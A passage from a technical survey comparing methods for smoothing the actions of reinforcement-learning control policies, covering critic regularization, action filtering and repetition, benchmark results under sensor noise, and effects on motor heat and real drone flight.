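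Spectral normalization can replace the penalty. The humanoid study that normalizes every layer states a limit of $2\lambda_{SN}/\sigma_a$ on the gradient of the log-probability, where $\lambda_{SN}$ is the coefficient on the last layer. The gradient formula guarantees this limit only if the sampled action lies within $2\sigma_a$ of the mean. About 95 percent of samples do with one motor, but with twelve motors the typical distance is about $3.5\,\sigma_a$. The limit on the slope of the mean action, $\lambda_{SN}$, doesn't depend on the sample and is the one that matters when the robot runs without exploration noise.

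### Guarantees and costs

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost in training | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Certified global bound, often very loose; needs exact singular values at the end | About one round of power iteration per layer and update | None |
| Cayley layers | Certified global bound; no slack from square linear layers, some from activations | A matrix inverse per layer and update | None once the weights are computed |
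| Sandwich layers | Certified global bound, as tight as the semidefinite program | A matrix inverse per layer and update | None after conversion to an ordinary network |
| LipsNet, constant $K$ | Local bound inside each linear region, with piecewise linear activations; jumps possible at borders | Derivatives of the Jacobian | Jacobian for every action |
| LipsNet, adaptive $K(x)$ | Approximate local bound where $K$ varies slowly | Derivatives of the Jacobian and a second network | Jacobian and second network for every action |
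| LipsNet++ | Trained tendency only | Jacobian penalty; windows of consecutive observations | Fourier filter, memory for $N$ observations, possible delay |
| SmODE | Bound on each neuron's rate of change, without the leak term; otherwise a trained tendency | Two to three times as long as an ordinary network | Six solver steps per action, stored neuron values, possible delay |
| Gradient penalty for humanoids | Trained tendency only | A second differentiation through the network | None |

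## Smoothing through the critic, filters and action sequences

The simplest answer to a jittery policy would be to filter its output, as engineers routinely do with conventional controllers. An exponential moving average, for example, replaces the policy's action $a_t$ with

$$u_t = (1-\beta)\,u_{t-1} + \beta\,a_t,$$

where a smaller $\beta$ gives a smoother signal.

### Why a filter behind the policy can fail

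Mysore and colleagues tested filtering on the one-number tracking problem. They gave a trained network a fixed goal and passed its actions through a median filter, an exponential moving average or a finite-impulse-response filter, which outputs a weighted sum of the last few actions. They had tuned the filters on a conventional PID controller so that it settled without overshooting. With the network, the median and exponential filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and the finite-impulse-response filter caused a complete loss of control.

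Mysore's group suspects that the network had overfitted to the unfiltered system and overcompensated when the response changed. But delay alone can make even the ideal policy oscillate, as it does when each error arrives one step late. If the filter averages the last $N$ actions with equal weights, a policy of steepness $k$ is stable only while

$$k < N\,\big(1-\cos(\pi/N)\big).$$

The limit is 2 without a filter ($N=1$), 0.95 for five actions and 0.49 for ten. Averaging five actions is therefore enough to make the ideal policy's swings grow until the action reaches its bound. Trained policies on this problem tended to be steeper than the ideal one, so even less averaging can make their swings grow.

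The filter also has a memory that the policy does not observe. For example, the ideal policy might start with an error of 0.3 and act through an exponential filter with $\beta = 0.5$ that starts at zero. After two steps the error and the policy's action are both zero, but the filter still outputs 0.075, which pushes the point past its goal. The policy cannot distinguish this situation from one in which the filter is at rest. The hidden filter state therefore breaks the Markov assumption in reinforcement learning, which is that the current observation and action determine the probabilities of what comes next.

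Training with the filter in place does not easily solve this. In preliminary tests by Mysore's group, the policy failed to learn at all unless its input included the missing history. With the history, it learned some simple tasks, but not drone control.

Even when a filter works, it smooths only the signal sent to the motors. The map from observations to actions stays as steep as before, and its steepness determines how far a false observation can move the action. Suppose a false observation shifts the policy's action by 1. If the shift is constant, the filter with $\beta=0.5$ passes on half of it in the first step, three quarters by the second and nearly all of it soon after. If the shift changes sign at every step, the filter cuts it to a third, so an adversary would push the action steadily in one direction.

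### ZAPS-DA: imitating a filter without delay

A filter lags because it has only past actions to work with. A zero-phase filter avoids the lag by using equally many past and future actions, which is impossible on a running machine but easy with recorded data. Shamass (2026), in *ZAPS-DA*, uses such a filter during training to produce targets for a second policy network:

1. SAC trains its policy as usual, and this policy collects all the data.
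2. A short buffer holds the latest 17 transitions. At each step, a Savitzky-Golay filter fits a parabola to the actions around the middle of the buffer and takes the parabola's central value, $\tilde a$. The window covers 17 actions for steering and 7 for the throttle.
3. The middle transition moves to the replay buffer together with $\tilde a$.
4. The second network, which has its own weights, learns to output $\tilde a$ from the observation alone by minimizing the squared error.
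5. Only the second network drives the car.

The smoothness loss does not affect the first policy, so the method also works with policies that are already trained. One observation does not determine all the neighboring actions the filter uses, so the second network cannot copy the filter exactly. Instead, it learns the average smoothed action for each observation.

ZAPS-DA changes the mapping from observations to actions. The deployed network has no memory, so its output is smooth only if it produces similar actions for successive observations. However, it is trained only on observations from the first policy's trajectories, and the loss does not limit its response to a falsified observation outside those trajectories.

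Shamass compared ZAPS-DA with CAPS in the driving simulator MetaDrive, using three training runs and 450 test episodes per method. SAC weights its reward for random actions by an entropy coefficient, which Shamass either fixed or adjusted automatically when testing CAPS. Steering jitter is the mean squared gap between the steering command and its moving average, and the last column gives the factor by which it fell.

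| Method | Reward | Arrived | Crashed | Jitter reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 252 | 83% | 9% | 1 |
| CAPS, automatic coefficient | 292 | 93% | 7% | 2.0 |
| CAPS, fixed coefficient | 282 | 86% | 12% | 3.2 |
| ZAPS-DA | 251 | 80% | 14% | 14.7 |

CAPS needed a lot of tuning to reach this result because training diverged at its published penalty weight. A causal moving average that reduced jitter as much as ZAPS-DA would lag by about 0.84 seconds, while the second network's median lag was zero.

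The second network seems to lose little reward. It earned 6.3 percent less than the SAC policy it imitated in a separate test on 150 paired episodes, and about the same in the table. But both versions of CAPS earned more, and ZAPS-DA crashed more often than SAC in all three runs. Shamass treats the increase in crashes as real and attributes it to the throttle filter, which removes some of the sharp braking that traffic requires. With a throttle window of 17 actions instead of 7, the second network crashed in 39 percent of episodes, compared with 13 percent for the policy it imitated.

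In a second simulator, where the car follows another car, ZAPS-DA matched SAC's reward and reduced steering jitter by a factor of 8 to 45, depending on the measure.

### PAVE: smoothing the critic's gradient

If the critic's gradient with respect to the action, $\nabla_a Q$, changes direction after a tiny change in state, a policy that follows it learns very different actions for nearly identical states. Lee and colleagues' method, PAVE (Policy-Aware Value-field Equalization), smooths this gradient without changing the policy's loss.

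It builds on their formula for how fast the critic's peak moves with the state, which divides the mixed derivative of $Q$ by its curvature. Suppose that at the peak the matrix of mixed derivatives $\nabla^2_{sa}Q$ has a norm of at most $M$, and that the critic curves downward by at least $\mu$ in every action direction. If this holds in all states, the best action according to the critic has a Lipschitz constant of at most $M/\mu$. PAVE adds three terms to the critic's loss, each with its own weight:

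$$L_{\text{MPR}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_a Q(s+\epsilon,a)-\nabla_a Q(s,a)\|^2,$$

$$L_{\text{VFC}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_a Q(s_t,a_t)-\nabla_a Q(s_{t+1},a_t)\|^2,$$

$$L_{\text{Curv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\max\big(0,\; v^T\nabla^2_{aa}Q\,v+\delta\big).$$

The first term, mixed-partial regularization, compares the gradient at a state with the gradient at a randomly shifted copy. For small Gaussian shifts $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\sigma^2\|\nabla^2_{sa}Q\|_F^2$, by the same calculation as for the spatial penalty in CAPS. The second term, vector field consistency, compares the gradients at successive states. The third term, curvature preservation, keeps the critic from becoming flat in the action. In this term, $v$ is a vector of random signs and $\delta$ is the required amount of curvature.

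A critic with one state variable and one action shows why the curvature term is needed. Let $Q(s,a) = -c\,(a-ks)^2$, so the best action is $ks$. The first loss is then $4\sigma^2c^2k^2$. Training can reduce it by lowering $k$, which smooths the policy, or by lowering $c$, which flattens the critic but leaves the slope of the best action unchanged. The third loss discourages this flattening because it becomes positive once $2c$ falls below $\delta$.

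This protection is weaker when the action has several dimensions. The random signs measure the sum of the curvatures along the action axes, so a critic that curves down by 3 along one axis and up by 1 along another passes with $\delta=1$, although the point is not a peak. The first two losses also can't distinguish errors in the critic from a real need for different actions in similar states, so they discourage a steep policy even when the task needs one.

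Lee and colleagues trained TD3 with PAVE on six simulated tasks. The share of visited states where the critic had the required downward curvature rose on five of them and ended between 64 and 100 percent. PAVE reduced how often the critic's gradient reversed direction between consecutive steps from 25.4 to 2.3 percent on Pendulum, but only from 35.5 to 33.3 percent on Ant. It had the best smoothness score on all six tasks, and adding CAPS to it on LunarLander brought no further gain. Applying spectral normalization to the critic's layers, which constrains the critic indiscriminately, reduced the return on LunarLander from 228 to −970.

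The evidence from Walker is less consistent. In one ablation, using the first two losses without the curvature term worsened the smoothness score from 1.828 to 2.095, as the theory predicts. In another, the same combination improved it from 1.990 to 1.497. Lee's group reports a score of 1.272 for the full method, but Ko and colleagues measured 1.991 for PAVE and 1.937 for plain TD3.

PAVE changes how the policy maps observations to actions, because a policy that follows a smoother critic learns actions that vary less with the observation. However, PAVE does not certify a limit on that variation, because the bound $M/\mu$ applies to the critic's best action and not to the policy network that approximates it. The losses also only encourage the conditions for the bound, and they do so only in states from the replay buffer.

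### DAMPER: return before smoothness

DAMPER leaves the critic alone and replaces the fixed weighted sum $g_R+\lambda g_T$ of the return and smoothness gradients. The projection described earlier removes any part of $g_T$ that opposes $g_R$ and leaves $\tilde g_T$. DAMPER then follows

$$g = g_R + w\,\frac{\|g_R\|}{\|g_T\|}\,\tilde g_T, \qquad w = \min\!\left(\frac{\|g_T\|}{\|g_R\|},\,1\right)^{1-\eta}.$$

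The designer chooses $\eta$ between 0 and 1. At $\eta=0$, DAMPER only shortens the smoothness gradient $g_T$ when it is longer than $g_R$. At $\eta=1$, it also lengthens $g_T$ to match $g_R$ when it is shorter. If $g_T$ is a hundredth as long as $g_R$ and the two do not conflict, a fixed weight of 1 leaves $g_T$ at that length, while DAMPER with $\eta=1$ makes it as long as $g_R$, as a fixed weight of 100 would. This matters late in training, because the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks as successive actions approach each other, so smoothing with a fixed weight weakens.

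The two rules also converge to different policies. A weighted sum settles where $g_R$ and $\lambda g_T$ cancel, a compromise between return and smoothness. DAMPER cannot settle there, because when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projection removes all of $g_T$ and the update follows $g_R$. In the earlier two-state example with a fixed critic, DAMPER would end with both actions at the critic's peaks, as far apart as they would be without smoothing. In practice, its smoothing probably depends on the critic rating many policies about equally, and on noisy gradients and a changing critic that keep training from settling.

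Ko and colleagues compared DAMPER at $\eta=1$ with 20 fixed weights between 0.05 and 1. On Hopper, the best smoothness score with a fixed weight was 0.714, against 0.240 for DAMPER. DAMPER can reach effective weights well above 1, so a larger fixed weight might come closer. But strong smoothing without the projection is risky. When they removed the projection, the return on Hopper fell from 3078 to 317.

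DAMPER changes the map in the same way as any temporal penalty, directly only along the path that the machine takes.

### Holding and repeating actions

Another way to prevent jitter is to change the action less often. In action chunking, the policy outputs a whole sequence of future actions at once, which means $h$ times as many outputs for a sequence of $h$ steps. Dual-Window Smoothing, which Liang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control*, introduced, keeps the ordinary output size. The policy chooses one action $a_t$, and for the next $h$ steps the machine executes

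$$u_{t+j} = w_j\,a_t, \qquad j=0,\dots,h-1.$$

In the default version all weights are 1 and $h=3$, so the machine holds each action for three steps. An alternative lets the action decay with weights 1, 2/3 and 1/3. In a task that needs a constant command, this decay adds a ripple, because the action jumps back up at the start of each window. Holding the action did slightly better in a simulated emergency-braking test.

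The second window concerns the critic. The usual training target assumes that the policy can choose a new action at the next step, which is no longer true. Liang and colleagues therefore sum the rewards over the window before using the critic's estimate:

$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\gamma^3 Q(s_{t+3},a_{t+3}).$$

They also add a small temporal penalty to the policy's loss, because the action can still jump between windows.

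In a simulated overtaking task, the complete method succeeded in every test episode and the unmodified baseline in none. The success rate was 50 percent with the execution window alone, 60 percent with the penalty alone and 65 percent with the critic's window alone. The penalty also accounts for much of the smoothing. On Reacher-Easy, action fluctuation was 0.12 with the complete method, 0.29 with a window of one step and 0.54 without the penalty.

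Holding an action changes only the signal, but training with the hold can also change the map. In the one-number problem, a policy $a_t=k\,e_t$ whose action lasts three steps turns an error $e$ into $(1-3k)\,e$. The previously ideal $k=1$ now doubles the error and flips its sign in every three-step window. The best choice becomes $k=1/3$, so training favors a flatter policy. A constant false reading of $\varepsilon$ still leaves the point at an error of $-\varepsilon$. The policy also ignores two of every three readings, so an adversary who knows the schedule has to falsify only the one it uses. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed window can hurt performance when conditions change abruptly within it.

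Policy inertia avoids the fixed schedule by deciding at every step whether to repeat. Chen and colleagues mix an ordinary policy $\pi^{\text{core}}$ with a repeat of the last action:

$$\pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t,a_{t-1}) = \mu\,\delta(a_{t-1}) + (1-\mu)\,\pi^{\text{core}}(\cdot\,|\,s_t).$$

Here $\delta(a_{t-1})$ puts all the probability on the previous action, and a second network computes the weight $\mu$ from the state and that action. If the core policy would switch with probability 0.6, then $\mu=0.5$ lowers this to 0.3. Training alternates between improving the core policy and improving $\mu$ for the mixture. On four driving tasks and four Atari games, the method switched actions much less often than SAC at a comparable return.

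Chen's group proves that for every core policy, there is some $\mu$ that does not increase oscillation or reduce return. As stated, this guarantees little, because $\mu=0$ always meets both conditions. The method also handles only actions chosen from a short list, and the group leaves continuous control to future work.

TAAC (temporally abstract actor-critic) handles continuous actions. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in *TAAC*, first let the policy sample a candidate action $\hat a$ and then compare it with the previous action $a^-$. The probability of switching to the candidate is

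$$\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)/\alpha}}{e^{Q(s,\hat a)/\alpha}+e^{Q(s,a^-)/\alpha}},$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ sets how decisive the comparison is. If the critic rates both actions equally, the chance of switching is one half, and if the candidate is better by $2\alpha$, it is 88 percent. In policy inertia, by contrast, $\mu$ does not depend on which new action the core policy samples.

Yu and colleagues designed TAAC mainly to explore and learn faster. Repeating an action carries exploration further in one direction. It also lets the critic learn from several real rewards at once, for as long as the policy that collected the data and the current policy both repeat. Averaged over 14 continuous-control tasks, TAAC clearly outperformed six baselines, and the trained policies still repeated many actions. However, the action signal may still not be smooth, because repetition makes changes less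 frequent but not necessarily smaller.

Policy inertia and TAAC mainly smooth the action signal. Neither limits how strongly a newly chosen action depends on the observation, and the decision to repeat the previous action depends on the same observation. A false observation can therefore cause a harmful switch or prevent a necessary one.

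## Comparisons in simulation, with and without random sensor noise

Most papers on smoothing report that their own method beats its predecessors. They use different tasks, algorithms and training budgets, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods. The first systematic comparison came in 2024, when Christmann and colleagues trained agents with seven methods under the same conditions.

### The 2024 benchmark

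Christmann's group sorted the methods into two classes. Loss regularization adds a penalty to the policy's training loss, as CAPS and L2C2 do. Architectural methods change the network. Those in the benchmark included LipsNet, spectral normalization of the output layer alone, and Liu-Lipschitz, a method from shape modeling that learns an upper limit for each layer and penalizes the product of the limits. There were also two hybrids, LipsNet with CAPS and LipsNet with L2C2.

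The researchers trained every method with PPO, nine runs per task, and compared each method's return and smoothness score with those of an unmodified policy. The eight tasks were four standard benchmarks (Pendulum, Reacher, LunarLander and Ant) and four robot simulations, in which a hand turned a cube and a four-legged robot imitated a recorded gait, followed velocity commands or stood on its hind legs.

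CAPS and L2C2 usually smoothed the actions moderately and lost little return. Spectral normalization and Liu-Lipschitz often smoothed more but lost far more return, and LipsNet's results varied from task to task. The hybrid methods ranked first. LipsNet with L2C2 lowered the smoothness score by 26.8 percent on average, and its worst reported loss of return was 2.8 percent. LipsNet with CAPS lowered the score by 28.4 percent but lost 21.9 percent of the return on the hand task.

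These figures leave out Ant and LunarLander, where the results varied widely between methods. On LunarLander, the return of LipsNet with L2C2 fell from 170 to −281, so 2.8 percent is not the worst case. Four of the scores Christmann and colleagues report also contradict their statement that every method improved on the unmodified policy's smoothness. On Pendulum, for example, the score was 0.94 with LipsNet and 0.77 without it.

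On the hand task, spectral normalization gave by far the best smoothness score, lowering it from 1.82 to 0.09, but it also reduced the return from 5025 to 166.

Training was also short. After 150,000 steps on Pendulum, the unmodified policy had a return of −944, whereas well-trained controllers reach about −150. The Pendulum ranking therefore compares controllers that mostly failed to balance the pendulum.

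### CATS against five other methods

In October 2026, Ahn and colleagues compared CATS, their temporal penalty with a rising weight, with five other methods and the unregularized algorithms. They used tuned versions of PPO and SAC on five tasks, and trained ten policies for each combination of task, algorithm and method. CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63.2 percent on average, and by 91.3 percent on Ant with PPO. The table gives the average change in smoothness score for every method, calculated from the published scores. Its last column counts the task-algorithm pairs in which the method's mean return fell below that of the unregularized policy.

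| Method | Average fall in score, PPO | Average fall in score, SAC | Lower return (of 10 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | 56% | 70% | 0 |
| ASAP | 32% | 45% | 4 |
| LipsNet++ | 38% | 20% | 6 |
| Grad-CAPS | 27% | 29% | 4 |
| CAPS | 31% | 21% | 5 |
| L2C2 | −7% | 1% | 6 |

CATS's gain in smoothness is much better established than its gain in return. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the smoothness of CATS and the unregularized policy overlap in only one of the ten pairs. For return, the intervals overlap in every pair except Ant with PPO, where CATS more than doubled the return.

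CATS also had a tuning advantage over four of the other methods. Ahn's group tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for this comparison, choosing the smoothest setting whose return was within or above the unregularized policy's confidence interval. For the other four methods, they used settings their laboratory had collected for the ASAP paper. Some of the gap between CATS and those four may therefore come from a better-chosen weight.

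The fixed-weight experiments by Ko and colleagues support the same conclusion. With TD3 on Ant, a plain temporal penalty with a weight of 0.75 gave a higher return and a lower smoothness score than CAPS, Grad-CAPS, ASAP, L2C2 and PAVE. On LunarLander and Hopper, a weight of 0.8 beat four of the five on both measures. Ko's group picked these weights after seeing the results, which biases the comparison toward the simple penalty. Still, the results suggest that the more elaborate methods often add less than careful tuning does.

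CATS also lengthened training the least, by 20 percent on Walker, compared with 29 to 84 percent for the other methods.

### The return lost at a given smoothness

Average scores don't show how much return is lost to a given amount of smoothing, because each method smooths by a different amount. Ahn's group corrected for this by comparing policies at matched smoothness, raising the penalty weights until each policy's smoothness score was within 10 percent of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Under strong smoothing, the temporal term of CAPS kept substantially more return than either the spatial term or LipsNet++.

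This comparison favors temporal penalties by design, since the smoothness score doesn't measure how flat the policy is in directions the machine doesn't move. Temporal penalties seem to smooth the motor commands with less loss of return, but a fair test of noise protection would compare policies that are equally sensitive to noise. Ahn and colleagues report one such case on Hopper, where CATS and LipsNet++ reacted to noise about equally, but with PPO their returns were 3002 and 1878.

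Researchers who use CAPS as a baseline have found the same trade-off. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a paper on steering robot policies, tested CAPS at two strengths. The success rate was 96.0 percent with weak penalties and 73.3 percent with strong ones, which made motion somewhat smoother. The strong setting had 50 times the spatial weight and 10 times the temporal weight, so the drop in success can't be attributed to either term alone. For humanoid control, *Athena-WBC* (2026) replaced smoothness penalties in the reward with CAPS or Grad-CAPS. At the weights tested, policies trained with CAPS tracked the reference motion more accurately, while those trained with Grad-CAPS moved more smoothly.

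### The same policies with noisy sensors

Ahn's group then tested the Hopper and Walker policies with a fresh random error added to every sensor reading. Each error was drawn uniformly between $-\sigma$ and $+\sigma$ times the reading's usual standard deviation, with $\sigma$ up to 0.5. At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29 times the reading's own. Each cell below gives the return without noise and then at $\sigma=0.5$.

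| Method | Hopper, PPO | Hopper, SAC | Walker, PPO | Walker, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2658 → 1343 | 2656 → 1114 | 3510 → 1652 | 4189 → 2902 |
| CAPS | 2440 → 1500 | 2856 → 1063 | 3626 → 2398 | 4651 → 3082 |
| L2C2 | 2704 → 1404 | 2965 → 1233 | 3342 → 1554 | 4413 → 3492 |
| ASAP | 2780 → 1343 | 3014 → 1427 | 3754 → 2079 | 4466 → 2987 |
| LipsNet++ | 1878 → 1228 | 2570 → 1384 | 2344 → 2109 | 4419 → 3692 |
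| CATS | 3002 → 1743 | 3046 → 1846 | 4071 → 2427 | 4714 → 3583 |

CATS had a higher mean return than the unregularized policy at all five noise levels in all four columns. The mean return was lower than the unregularized policy's in 3 of these 20 noisy settings for ASAP, 7 for CAPS, 9 for L2C2 and 10 for LipsNet++. On Hopper with PPO, LipsNet++ had a lower mean return at every noise level. Many of these differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, but they rule out the assumption that a smoother policy always performs better under noise.

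Much of CATS's lead under noise was also present without noise. On Walker with PPO, for example, CATS led by 561 on clean observations and by 775 at the highest noise level. On Hopper with PPO, the two policies lost almost the same amount under noise, 1259 and 1315. The clearest benefit is on Hopper with SAC, where the lead grew from 390 to 732 and the confidence intervals at $\sigma=0.5$ are well separated.

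Noise also made the actions less smooth. On Hopper with SAC, the score of CATS rose from 0.259 to 1.429 and that of the unregularized policy from 1.507 to 2.501, so the advantage of CATS shrank from nearly sixfold to less than twofold. On Walker with PPO, CATS was smoother than CAPS without noise (0.407 against 0.505), but CAPS was smoother once $\sigma$ reached 0.3, and at 0.5 it scored 0.961 against 1.116 for CATS. One would expect this if the spatial term of CAPS flattens the policy in directions that a temporal penalty affects only indirectly.

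Ahn and colleagues directly measured each policy's sensitivity to noise as half the mean squared difference between its action on the true observation and its actions on ten noisy copies. CATS was about as insensitive as several methods with an explicit spatial penalty, except on LunarLander with SAC. With PPO and $\sigma=0.25$, its sensitivity was 0.00012 on Ant, 0.0026 on Hopper and 0.0100 on Walker. These values correspond to typical action changes (the square root of twice the sensitivity) of about 0.015, 0.07 and 0.14, for actions that range from −1 to 1.

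On Hopper, raising $\sigma$ sixfold from 0.05 to 0.30 raised the sensitivity 35-fold, close to the 36-fold increase for a perfectly linear policy. Over this range, then, the average response to random noise comes mostly from the policy's local slopes rather than from sharp switches in its actions. The policy could still switch sharply in directions that random errors rarely hit.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, ran a smaller noise test with more repetitions. They trained 20 policies per setting on a double pendulum, Hopper and a 15-segment swimming robot, using two algorithms, and tested them with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. The original L2C2 hardly smoothed the policies, which agrees with Ahn's results and is somewhat more convincing because Kobayashi invented the method. A revised version uses a distance weight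 that still works with many sensors, an unbounded divergence, and more emphasis on the worst pairs of states in each batch. The revised version was smoother in every case and raised the return in all but one.

In the same test, the gradient penalty for humanoid robots made the double pendulum jitter under noise with one of the algorithms. Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute this to the penalty's focus on extremely small shifts in the observation, since it flattens the policy at a visited state but noise moves the observation farther away. However, they had lowered the penalty's weight from its published value until training worked, so a weak penalty could also have caused the jitter.

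### Two verdicts on LipsNet++

Song and colleagues claim that LipsNet++ achieves state-of-the-art noise robustness and action smoothness, in simulation and on real machines. In the comparison by Ahn's group, LipsNet++ had a lower return than the unregularized policy in six of ten pairs of environment and algorithm. On Pendulum with PPO, its return was −671, against −218 for the unregularized policy, and its actions were also less smooth.

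The two verdicts conflict less if robustness is measured as the share of return that a policy keeps under noise. At $\sigma=0.5$, LipsNet++ lost 10 percent of its clean return on Walker with PPO and 16 percent with SAC, less than any other method in the table. It also lost the smallest share on Hopper with PPO, and had the highest return on Walker with SAC at that noise level. Its filter may well work as Song's group intended. Its main problem with PPO is a low return even without noise, which also leaves it less return to lose.

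It is less clear why LipsNet++ starts low. Ahn's group took the hyperparameter values from Song's experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite and applied them to other tasks. They tried all eight combinations of those values, but the best values for the new tasks may lie outside them. LipsNet++ also got the same number of tuning trials as CATS despite having three hyperparameters to tune instead of one, so its options were explored less thoroughly.

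The base algorithm also affects the results. Song and colleagues' project page recommends the network for almost all actor-critic algorithms, including PPO and SAC. In Ahn's tests, the network earned a lower return than the unregularized policy on four of five tasks with PPO, but on only two with SAC.

Finally, both groups compared their own method with a rival's. Researchers know how their own method tends to fail and notice when a run has gone wrong, but they rarely know someone else's code as well. A comparison by a group with no competing method would settle more than another by either of these groups.

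### DAMPER and POISE

Ko and colleagues tested DAMPER on six tasks with TD3 and SAC, training five policies per setting. DAMPER lowered the smoothness score in all 12 task-algorithm pairs, by an average of 63 percent with TD3 and 42 percent with SAC. It had the best score among the compared methods in eight of the pairs.

A newer method, POISE, changes the critic as PAVE does but combines PAVE's separate penalties into one. If the critic's gradient with respect to a single action changes by $u$ between two states, and its downward curvature is $B$, then keeping the old best action lowers the estimated value by about $u^2/(2B)$. For $u=1$, the drop is 0.5 when $B=1$ and 0.05 when $B=10$. POISE penalizes a version of this drop, whereas PAVE's gradient penalties are the same in both cases. *POISE* (2026) reports that, on average, the method divided TD3's smoothness score by 5.9 and SAC's by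 2.3, while PAVE divided TD3's by 2.2.

Both studies use the PAVE paper's test procedure, so their results on the three walking tasks are comparable. Each cell gives the mean return followed by the smoothness score.

| Task and algorithm | No smoothing (DAMPER study) | DAMPER | No smoothing (POISE study) | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TD3 | 4749 / 2.044 | 5281 / 1.261 | 4856 / 2.158 | 5559 / 0.726 |
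| Hopper, TD3 | 3604 / 3.061 | 3078 / 0.240 | 3595 / 2.645 | 3208 / 0.561 |
| Walker, TD3 | 4596 / 1.937 | 4275 / 0.346 | 4596 / 1.818 | 4503 / 0.358 |
| Ant, SAC | 5001 / 1.935 | 4564 / 1.207 | 5380 / 1.994 | 5036 / 0.638 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3059 / 0.708 | 3384 / 0.571 | 3168 / 0.778 | 2698 / 0.184 |
| Walker, SAC | 4771 / 0.747 | 4402 / 0.268 | 4843 / 0.712 | 4528 / 0.329 |

Neither method is better throughout, and with both, smoother actions usually came with lower returns. DAMPER's mean return fell by 7 to 15 percent in four of the table's six rows, and POISE's fell by 2 to 15 percent in five. Of POISE's drops, only the 11 percent on Hopper with TD3 is statistically clear.

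Both groups also tuned their methods to each task. Ko's group chose the strength of DAMPER separately for every pair. A more serious problem is that the main POISE results use weights selected on the test runs. A single weight chosen on separate runs smoothed even more with TD3, by a factor of 6.2, but gave a lower return than the task-specific weights on four of the six tasks.

With five training runs, even baseline scores vary widely between studies. Plain SAC earned 163 on LunarLander in the DAMPER study and 265 in the POISE study. For PAVE on Walker with TD3, the POISE study found a smoothness score of 1.49, between the conflicting scores from Lee's and Ko's groups. A method that leads by 10 or 20 percent in one of these papers could easily trail in the next, but reductions by a factor of three or more are unlikely to be due to chance.

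The POISE study also added observation noise on Hopper and Walker. POISE had the lowest smoothness score at every noise level, but the published comparison doesn't include returns under noise. Under a different disturbance, in which the simulator held each action for four steps, POISE lost 42 percent of its return on Hopper and 34 percent on Walker, while every other method lost at least 81 percent.

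### What the noise tests cover

The evidence suggests that the better smoothing methods keep commands steadier under random sensor noise. The best of them also keep a higher return, though the size of that benefit depends on the task and the algorithm. Most of the evidence comes from two simulated walking robots.

The simulator in these tests drew every sensor error at random, whereas an adversary would choose errors based on the policy or what the robot was doing. The sensitivity figures are averages over these random errors, so they don't give an upper limit on how far a deliberately chosen error of the same size could move the action.

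## Wear, energy use and transfer to real machines

Simulated motors do not heat up or wear out, so a comparison in simulation can show that one controller's commands are smoother than another's, but not how much that smoothness would benefit a real machine. On a real machine, jitter adds to heat and wear, and it can stop a controller that succeeded in simulation from working at all.

### From jittery commands to hot motors

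The torque of an electric motor is roughly proportional to the current in its windings, and the heat in the windings grows with the square of that current. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a study of walking robots, therefore uses the sum of squared torques as a stand-in for energy use. Because torque is squared, jitter produces more heat even when the average torque stays the same. For example, if a motor holding a steady torque of 1 produces 1 unit of heat per second, the same motor alternating between −4 and 6 has an average torque of 1 but produces an average of (16 + 36)/2 = 26 units per second.

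The motor spends energy speeding up and braking its own rotor, and each reversal knocks the gear teeth across the play between them. If the commands contain a natural frequency of the machine's frame, the vibration builds up. The motion sensors then detect it, the policy responds to the readings, and the oscillation can sustain itself.

Simulators usually leave out the limits that would discourage abrupt commands. *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) explains that simulated motors deliver any torque in any state, so training tends to produce bang-bang control. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* points out that real motors also have finite bandwidth, so they can't follow very rapid changes.

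A motor that responds late has the same effect as a late observation. In the one-number tracking problem, either one makes the policy that would otherwise be optimal oscillate forever. Training in a simulator without delay therefore favors a policy that fails on a machine with such a delay.

*LoComposition* (2026) describes an extreme case with the four-legged Unitree Go2. A policy trained without operational limits, such as a cap on joint torque, seemed to master rough terrain by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator.

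One remedy is to correct the simulator. *Cooperative Bearing-Only Target Pursuit via Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured how real ground vehicles respond to a sudden change in commanded speed, then adjusted the control gains in training until the simulated vehicles sped up the same way. This removes a known mismatch, but every simulator has others that nobody has measured.

### The CAPS drone

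Mysore and colleagues used CAPS to train controllers for a real quadrotor drone. The controllers had to turn the drone about three axes at the rates a pilot requested. Neuroflight, an earlier neural controller, tracked these rates well, but its motor commands oscillated so much that the motors could overheat. Only a handful of its trained agents were fit to fly.

Mysore's group kept Neuroflight's learning algorithm (PPO), network and deployment procedure, but replaced its elaborate reward with a simple one for tracking error and minimum thrust, and added the CAPS penalties. They trained ten agents for each version of the penalty and compared them with the best Neuroflight agent, supplied by its developers. They also flew a tuned PID controller, the standard engineering method, which sets each command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The table gives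 smoothness scores multiplied by 1,000.

| Controller | Tracking error in flight (deg/s) | Current in flight (A) | Score in simulation | Score in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| PPO, temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| PPO, spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| PPO, full CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

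With CAPS the drone drew 79 percent less current than with Neuroflight and 40 percent less than with the PID controller, but it tracked less accurately. Its error was 79 percent larger than with Neuroflight and 85 percent larger than with the PID controller. Mysore and colleagues consider an average error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight. It probably is for many purposes, but it may not be for racing.

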